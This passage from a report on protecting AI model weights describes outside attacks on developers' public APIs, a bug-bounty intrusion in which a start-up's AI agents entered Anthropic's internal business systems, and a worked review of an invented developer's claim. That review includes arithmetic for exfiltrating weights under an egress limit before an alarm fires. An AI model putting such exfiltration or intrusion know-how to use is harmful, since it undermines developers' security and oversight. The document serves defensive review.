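Outsiders can examine part of a developer's interface without the developer's help. Any customer can see which fields the public API accepts, and researchers such as Carlini, Panfilov and their colleagues have found flaws this way. But outsiders can't see whether employees have another route to the weights, how many copies exist or whether the egress limit works.

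| Company | What it has described | What outsiders found at its public API | Evidence about access to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Egress limits, without figures, and an early design for confidential inference | Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning | Its own admission of weakness against state-backed hackers, and a rating known through unnamed people |
| OpenAI | Distillation attempts, in a letter to Congress | Carlini and colleagues copied the last layer of two older models, and Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning | A rating known through unnamed people |
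| Google | Proxies for its production machines, in detail, and a two-sentence recommendation for models | Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning | Its own account of its general production systems |

The checks on public APIs have been more convincing, because the researchers published their methods and the companies changed their products in response. For access to the weights, outsiders mostly have to rely on what the companies say. AWS set a better example by publishing an outside review of Nitro, although the review covered only the design.

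Security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic helped with the SL5 draft, but that doesn't show that either company endorses it or uses its controls. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches companies' practices to the Code's measures, but it predates the 2026 evidence in the table.

### The Cathedral intrusion

In early October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral, which was taking part in Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, told Anthropic that it had broken into some of the company's internal systems. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's researchers tried for a few days without success, and that its AI agents then took less than 12 hours to find a way in through flaws in other companies' business software.

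The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer information, and Slack messages. Anthropic confirms that they entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It says they did not reach source code, model weights, customers' messages or the models' answers.

Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of this activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. This doesn't show how much the monitoring missed. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the Washington Post's reporting, Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Alex Stamos, head of security at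 the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thinks they reveal a gap in how Anthropic deals with outside software suppliers.

Each company has a commercial interest in its own version. Cathedral sells security services to the American government, and Anthropic was preparing to offer its shares to the public.

The intrusion is weak evidence about whether the weights were secure. Business software and inference servers can be on separate networks with separate logins, so breaking into the business software doesn't show that an attacker could enter the inference servers. It doesn't show that the weights were safe either, because neither account describes an attempt to reach them from the business systems.

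Attackers can still use business systems to reach more sensitive ones. In an earlier case that RAND cites, attackers entered the retailer Target's network through its heating and ventilation supplier, then reached systems holding customers' data. Chat messages at an AI company might contain passwords or explain who approves access to the weights. A more informative test would give an outside team the same access that Cathedral gained and ask it to change the proxy's policy or reach the replica of the inference server.

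### Reviewing an invented developer's claim

Suppose a developer called Larkfield announces, "Our model weights are reachable only through a hardened API." Its model takes up 2 TB at 16 bits per weight. A customer sends a reviewer, who asks for five pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | What Larkfield provides | What the reviewer concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of copies | Nine on production servers, two encrypted backups and three on a research cluster | Thirty researchers can read the research copies directly |
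| Request counts for November | 75,000,000 in the proxy's log and 75,022,000 on the servers | A nightly job connects directly for speed and accounts for the extra 22,000 |
| Outside test | Two testers spent ten days on the public API, without code or staff logins, and found nothing | Some evidence against ordinary outsiders, but none about insiders |
| Egress limit | 200 GB a day, although normal traffic is 15 GB | A thief could use 185 GB a day without slowing the service |
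| Dummy-data test | One test this year, with an alarm after 31 hours | The alarm may come too late |

The inventory alone shows that "only" is inaccurate. At Nevo's figure of 2 percent risk per person, the chance of at least one leak among 30 researchers is about 45 percent. The nightly job is a second exception, and an attacker who took it over would bypass all the proxy's checks.

The claim that the API is "hardened" is partly true. It withstood a short test, but the egress limit gives little protection against someone who gets past the API. With RAND's tenfold reduction, a thief needs only 200 GB and could send that out in about 26 hours, five hours before the alarm would go off.

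The reviewer suggests a more accurate statement: "Customers reach our production model only through a text API. Thirty researchers can read other copies directly, and one internal job bypasses the proxy." Larkfield may not want to publish the second sentence, since attackers would learn where to look, but it can share that sentence with the customer in confidence and drop the word "only" from its public statement.

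Larkfield should first move the researchers to an interface with an output cap, because they can most easily copy the full weights. It can then send the nightly job through the proxy and lower the egress limit to 20 GB a day, which leaves room for normal traffic. Stealing the weights would then take at least ten days, long enough for the alarm to come in time even at its current speed. Finally, Larkfield should hire a new outside team and give it the code, staff logins and a replica of the server.

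Even after these changes, the original claim would be too strong, because administrators could still restore the backups. If two people must approve each restoration and the new team fails to get around that rule, Larkfield could say that no employee acting alone can copy the weights, and name the team that tested this.
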